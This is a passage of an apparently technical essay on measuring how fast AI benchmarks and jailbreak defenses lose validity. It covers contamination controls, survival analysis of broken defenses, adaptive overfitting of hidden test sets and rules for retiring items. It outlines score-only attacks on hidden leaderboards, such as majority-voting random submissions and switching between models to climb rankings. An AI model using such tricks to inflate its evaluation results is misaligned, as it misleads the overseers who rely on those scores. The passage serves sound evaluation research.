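The selecting models have the highest ratio partly because the author kept items that those models had missed by bad luck. Other models from before release are the right control group because they didn't have that bad luck but still fail the public items more often, since the filter also favored hard items. Retained signal relative to them is 0.75 / 1.25, or 0.6. Using the selecting models as the control would give 0.5, because it would count their bad luck as lost validity.

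This is a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how the gap between two measurements differs between an exposed group and an unexposed one. With ratios, the "differences" are differences in logarithms:

ln(retained signal) = ln(public/fresh, newer models) − ln(public/fresh, older models)

The method assumes that without publication the two groups would have had the same ratio. Economists call this the assumption of parallel trends.

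Some benchmarks release a new edition every year, so evaluators can compare editions from before and after a model's training cutoff. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) did this and found that its contamination score was typically 5 to 15 points lower for the later editions. The score is meant to detect reliance on memorized material, so it can help show when exposure began, but it can't replace a fresh form of the test for measuring lost validity.

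### When the newer models are also stronger

Rising ability can violate the assumption of parallel trends even when nothing has leaked. Suppose the fresh items are slightly harder, so that every model's odds of failing one are 1.5 times its odds of failing a public item. An older model fails 40% of the public items and 50% of the fresh ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. A much stronger, newer model fails 10% and 14.3%, a gap of 4.3 points.

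The gap is 10 points for the older model and 4.3 for the newer one, which suggests that the public test became relatively harder. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.7, which suggests instead that the test lost an eighth of its signal, a half-life of about five years if the models came out a year apart. Only a comparison of odds correctly shows no change, and only because the example assumes that extra difficulty multiplies every model's odds of failure by the same factor.

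This problem is well known in economics. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, notes that trends parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) works out when the choice of scale makes no difference and proposes ways to test for this. An evaluator can at least calculate the result on all three scales. If the results differ on whether there was any decay, the data don't establish whether there was.

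Control models of similar ability would avoid the problem, but Xiao and Cheng found few when they grouped models by release date, before or after each benchmark. In data on 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine of the benchmarks had no models that predated them. With 69 models, the few that predated GSM8K were so weak that the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the items. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the models' release dates, where the two groups overlapped in ability. On that benchmark, exposure raised the odds of a correct answer by about 28%.

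Another option is to train models that differ only in the date of their data. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used eight such models, each with 4 billion parameters and trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024. If benchmarks had leaked onto the web after release, later models should have assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers. The paper found no such increase on six popular benchmarks, and no detectable change in how strongly the models preferred correct answers to wrong ones.

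This comparison is much cleaner than one between commercial models. It suggests that ordinary web pages were not a major source of leakage for these benchmarks, but it covers only small models and one filtered collection of web text. Developers also train on purchased data, synthetic problems and question-and-answer collections, where leakage may be much worse.

### Defenses that nobody has broken yet

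An evaluation of a jailbreak defense can lose its validity all at once, on the day someone finds an attack that works, so it is natural to measure the time until that happens. Survival analysis can estimate this time even if some defenses remain unbroken.

If a defense has withstood serious attacks for 24 months and is still unbroken, the calculation should include it as a censored case with a lifetime of at least 24 months. Many break dates are also uncertain. If a defense withstood a strong attack in month 6 and failed against another in month 18, it became breakable at some point in between.

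Let S(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup> be the probability that a defense survives for *t* months. Suppose testers have attacked three defenses:

| Defense | Test results | Probability of these results |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed its first serious test, in month 12 | 1 − S(12) |
| B | Withstood a test in month 6, failed in month 18 | S(6) − S(18) |
| C | Withstood a test in month 24 | S(24) |

The best estimate of *h* is the value that maximizes the product of these probabilities, here about 14 months. Leaving out C because it has no break date would lower the estimate to about 5 months. With only three defenses, the 95% range is roughly 4 to 86 months.

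Time counts toward a defense's survival only while someone is trying to break it. If nobody has attacked a defense since month 3, it should be censored at month 3, however old it is. Testing defenses early also helps. If every defense in the data failed its first serious test, as most of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025 did, the best estimate of the half-life is zero, and the data would fit just as well if none of the defenses had ever worked.

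Gurov (2026) shows how easily such an analysis goes wrong in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, a study of 32.5 million lines of software. Counting moved and rewritten lines as dead cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3. Researchers who study AI defenses must similarly decide whether one harmful answer counts as a break or only a universal jailbreak does. Programmers also tend to delete lines in batches, and nine of the fifteen effects Gurov estimated looked significant only when each line was treated as independent. Defenses that rely on the same idea may likewise all fall to one attack, in which case twelve broken defenses are much weaker evidence than twelve independent failures would be.

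Companies can also withdraw a defense before anyone breaks it. Treating that as ordinary censoring assumes that withdrawn defenses were no closer to failing than the others. That assumption is doubtful if companies withdraw the defenses they are worried about.

### Months, generations, hours or submissions

A half-life measured in months is easiest to plan around, but leakage depends on when developers collect data and release models. If a model's training cutoff is nine months before its release, it can't have trained on test items published in those nine months. A new test may therefore seem stable until the first models trained after its publication come out.

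When tests lose validity because developers improve their models, it may be better to measure half-life in model generations. The retained signal of the attacks that Google saved from Gemini 2.0 fell from about 0.92 to between 0.19 and 0.34 on the next generation, a half-life of 0.4 to 0.7 generations. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models. Estimating a half-life from that result would also require running new attacks on each model.

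Model generations also vary in size. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes the days since a model's release, the number and scale of later releases, and changes in the surrounding system, such as tools or search. Iacono chose 40 studies of AI models for variety and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model. Without that, later researchers can't tell which generation a result belongs to.

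Attacker hours are a good unit for a defense's half-life because the rate of attack can change so much. Suppose a safeguard has a half-life of 500 attacker hours. If attackers spend 50 hours a month on it, it has an even chance of lasting 10 months. A public contest like Anthropic's, which drew about 3,700 hours in a week, would reach 500 hours in about a day.

The half-life of a hidden test that developers can take repeatedly is best measured in scored submissions, because each score reveals a little about the items.

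### What scores reveal about a hidden test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs only the test scores. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden items and 1,000 submissions, the combined guesses would score about 61% on the test but only 50% on new items. In general, the gap between the two scores can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden items.

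The same thing can happen to an analyst acting in good faith. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which none of 10,000 variables had any relation to the outcome. The simulated analyst picked 500 variables that correlated with the outcome in both the training data and the hidden data, then tested the resulting model on the same hidden data. The model appeared to be 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50%.

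Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the hidden data. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its scores on the training data and the hidden data. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they are far apart, it returns the score on the hidden data with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops returning scores.

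Dwork and colleagues prove that a reusable hidden test set can accurately answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with its number of items, as long as few of the queries overfit the training data. But the constants in the proof are so large that the theorem as stated requires about 70 million hidden items to answer 1,000 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even when fewer than ten of the queries overfit. They say these settings aren't meant for direct use. In their simulation, looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 items.

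Blum and Hardt's simpler solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, a score can improve at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test set. The possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root.

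The guarantee is still weak for small tests. With a 5-point margin and 1,000 submissions, the proof allows an error of about 16 points on a test with 10,000 items. On a test with HarmBench's 400 items, it allows 61 points, which is too large to be useful. These are worst cases, and when Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the ordinary scores showed little overfitting and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking.

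Later work found several weaknesses in the Ladder, including one that causes severe overfitting on small tests (*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, 2016). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a participant with many accounts can learn more, so the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Safety tests face a more serious problem because they often report several scores, such as one for each kind of harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the Ladder's advantage can disappear in this case. A model that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting of the scores, so many more submissions reveal information about the test items. Once the number of separate scores reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of submissions, the number of items needed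 grows with √k again in the worst case.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four existing language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions that switched between two models depending on the prompt. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it ended up wrongly ranked first in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when it saw task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. They do not establish how often ordinary development causes such errors.

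Submissions to a benchmark can accumulate quickly. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), participants in four competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. With k = 10,000 scores and n = 100 tasks, √(k/n) is 10. The largest possible error is 1, so the theoretical bound doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. The organizers considered overfitting a significant risk, so they gave ARC-AGI-2 two hidden sets.

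None of these guarantees covers leaked items or changes in what the test should measure. The proofs assume that the items stay secret and that the new data come from the same source as the old.

### Ratings of how long a benchmark will last

An author who has no measurements yet might want to predict a benchmark's lifetime from its design. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, which rates benchmarks from 0 to 100 on longevity and four other qualities. The paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. Experts estimate how serious each problem is and how much each precaution helps. For example, they rate the severity of unlimited testing by developers at 0.8 and estimate that restricting access makes it 70% less likely, so a benchmark that restricts access gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points before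 conversion to the 100-point scale.

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, had the highest longevity rating among 26 benchmarks, at 75. The private version of ARC-AGI was next with 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and GSM8K scored 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to academic authors publishing their data so that others can reproduce results.

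The ratings are a useful checklist, but there is little evidence that they predict how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared them with the speed of progress on only seven benchmarks, which they consider far too few to support a conclusion. Scores did rise most slowly on the private ARC-AGI, as its rating would suggest. Another limitation is that progress toward a perfect score measures saturation, not lost validity.

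The ratings also require considerable judgment. When five of the paper's authors independently rated one benchmark, BBQ, their agreement was moderate (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). BenchRisk grew out of work on AILuminate and its predecessor, and shares at least one author with AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this history could bias the ratings in either direction.

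Work that uses the term "half-life" has not estimated how fast evaluations lose validity. Huang and colleagues apply the term to the difficulty range of their Taiwanese benchmark, not to its validity. Iacono uses it as a metaphor and says the study doesn't estimate a rate of decay.

Anyone who publishes a half-life should say whether it applies to a benchmark's ranking of models or to its failure rates. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on original items and on paraphrases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. The correlation was 0.972 when they used newly written items instead of paraphrases. Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and contamination may have become less even across models since then. But if contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, a benchmark can remain good at ranking models long after its failure rates have become too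 low for a developer to rely on when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Sudden losses and recoveries

A constant rate describes the decline poorly when a single event causes most of it. Suppose the refusal test in the worked example kept all its signal for ten months, until a developer trained on a file containing the public items. The measurement at 12 months would still give 0.4 and a half-life of 9 months. But the formula would put retained signal at 0.5 in month 9, when it was actually 1. For month 24 it would give 0.16, when retained signal might still be 0.4.

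A measurement at six months would help distinguish gradual decay, which predicts 0.63, from a later leak, which predicts 1. But with 200 items in each form, the difference is less than two standard errors. The author would need a larger test or direct evidence of a leak, such as a model that can recite the items.

A half-life can describe a group of tests even when each test fails suddenly, because the group's average retained signal declines smoothly. If every test has a 5% chance each month of a leak that makes it useless, half of them will be useless after about 13.5 months. This works only if the monthly risk is steady, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that contamination worsened sharply within a single month in late 2026, spreading from later stages of training to base models.

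The loss can also happen once and then stop. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, about 39% of the jailbreak prompts that worked reliably on one model no longer did so on a model retrained on the same text. A second retraining wouldn't remove another 39% of the remaining prompts, because the third model would differ from the first no more than the second did. A half-life fitted to the first retraining would therefore overestimate later losses.

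Retained signal can recover temporarily. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared small models that saw leaked test items early in training with copies that did not. The contaminated models' advantage shrank as training continued, then grew again after further training on tasks similar to the test. A measurement taken in between would have shown almost no effect from the leak.

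### When to replace the items

If decay is gradual, the half-life determines how often to replace items. To keep retained signal above a chosen minimum, an author must replace them after

t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / minimum)

If the minimum retained signal is 0.8 and the half-life is 9 months, the items should be replaced after 9 × 0.32, or about 3, months. At that point, a model that fails 15% of fresh items would still fail 12% of the public ones. If the half-life could be anywhere from 5 to 30 months, the replacement interval could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 months. An author who can't tolerate a lower retained signal should therefore start near 2 months and wait longer only if later measurements show a longer half-life.

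Staggering the replacements takes less work. Replacing all 200 public items every three months means writing about 67 a month. If the author instead replaces a sixth of them each month, or about 33, the items range from new to six months old, and retained signal for the whole test stays at about 0.8. The new items must match the old ones in difficulty, or changes in the test will look like changes in the models.

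*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the upkeep of the computer-work benchmark Terminal-Bench, notes that tasks can break after release when the software packages or websites they depend on change. Sealed items can break in the same way, and adding new items doesn't repair old ones. If 4% of the tasks in each form of the worked example became impossible, the model would fail about 10% of the public items and 18% of the fresh ones. Retained signal would then seem to be 0.53 instead of 0.4, and the half-life 13 months instead of 9. Maintainers therefore need to check that tasks still work before they measure decay.

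A schedule is less useful for handling a sudden leak than a rule about when to withdraw the test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists possible grounds for withdrawal, including contamination, many labeling errors, and tasks that models have effectively solved. An author could add a numerical threshold, such as a retained signal below 0.8 on two models from different developers, and announce it at release.

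Another way to avoid the problem is to use each set of items only once. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes that developers submit their final models before anyone outside the organizing team sees the tasks. The organizers would run every model under the same conditions, then publish the tasks and the scoring code. The items wouldn't need to stay valid after the event, but the organizers would have to write a new exam each time. Comparing results across years would again depend on how well the organizers matched the exams' difficulty.
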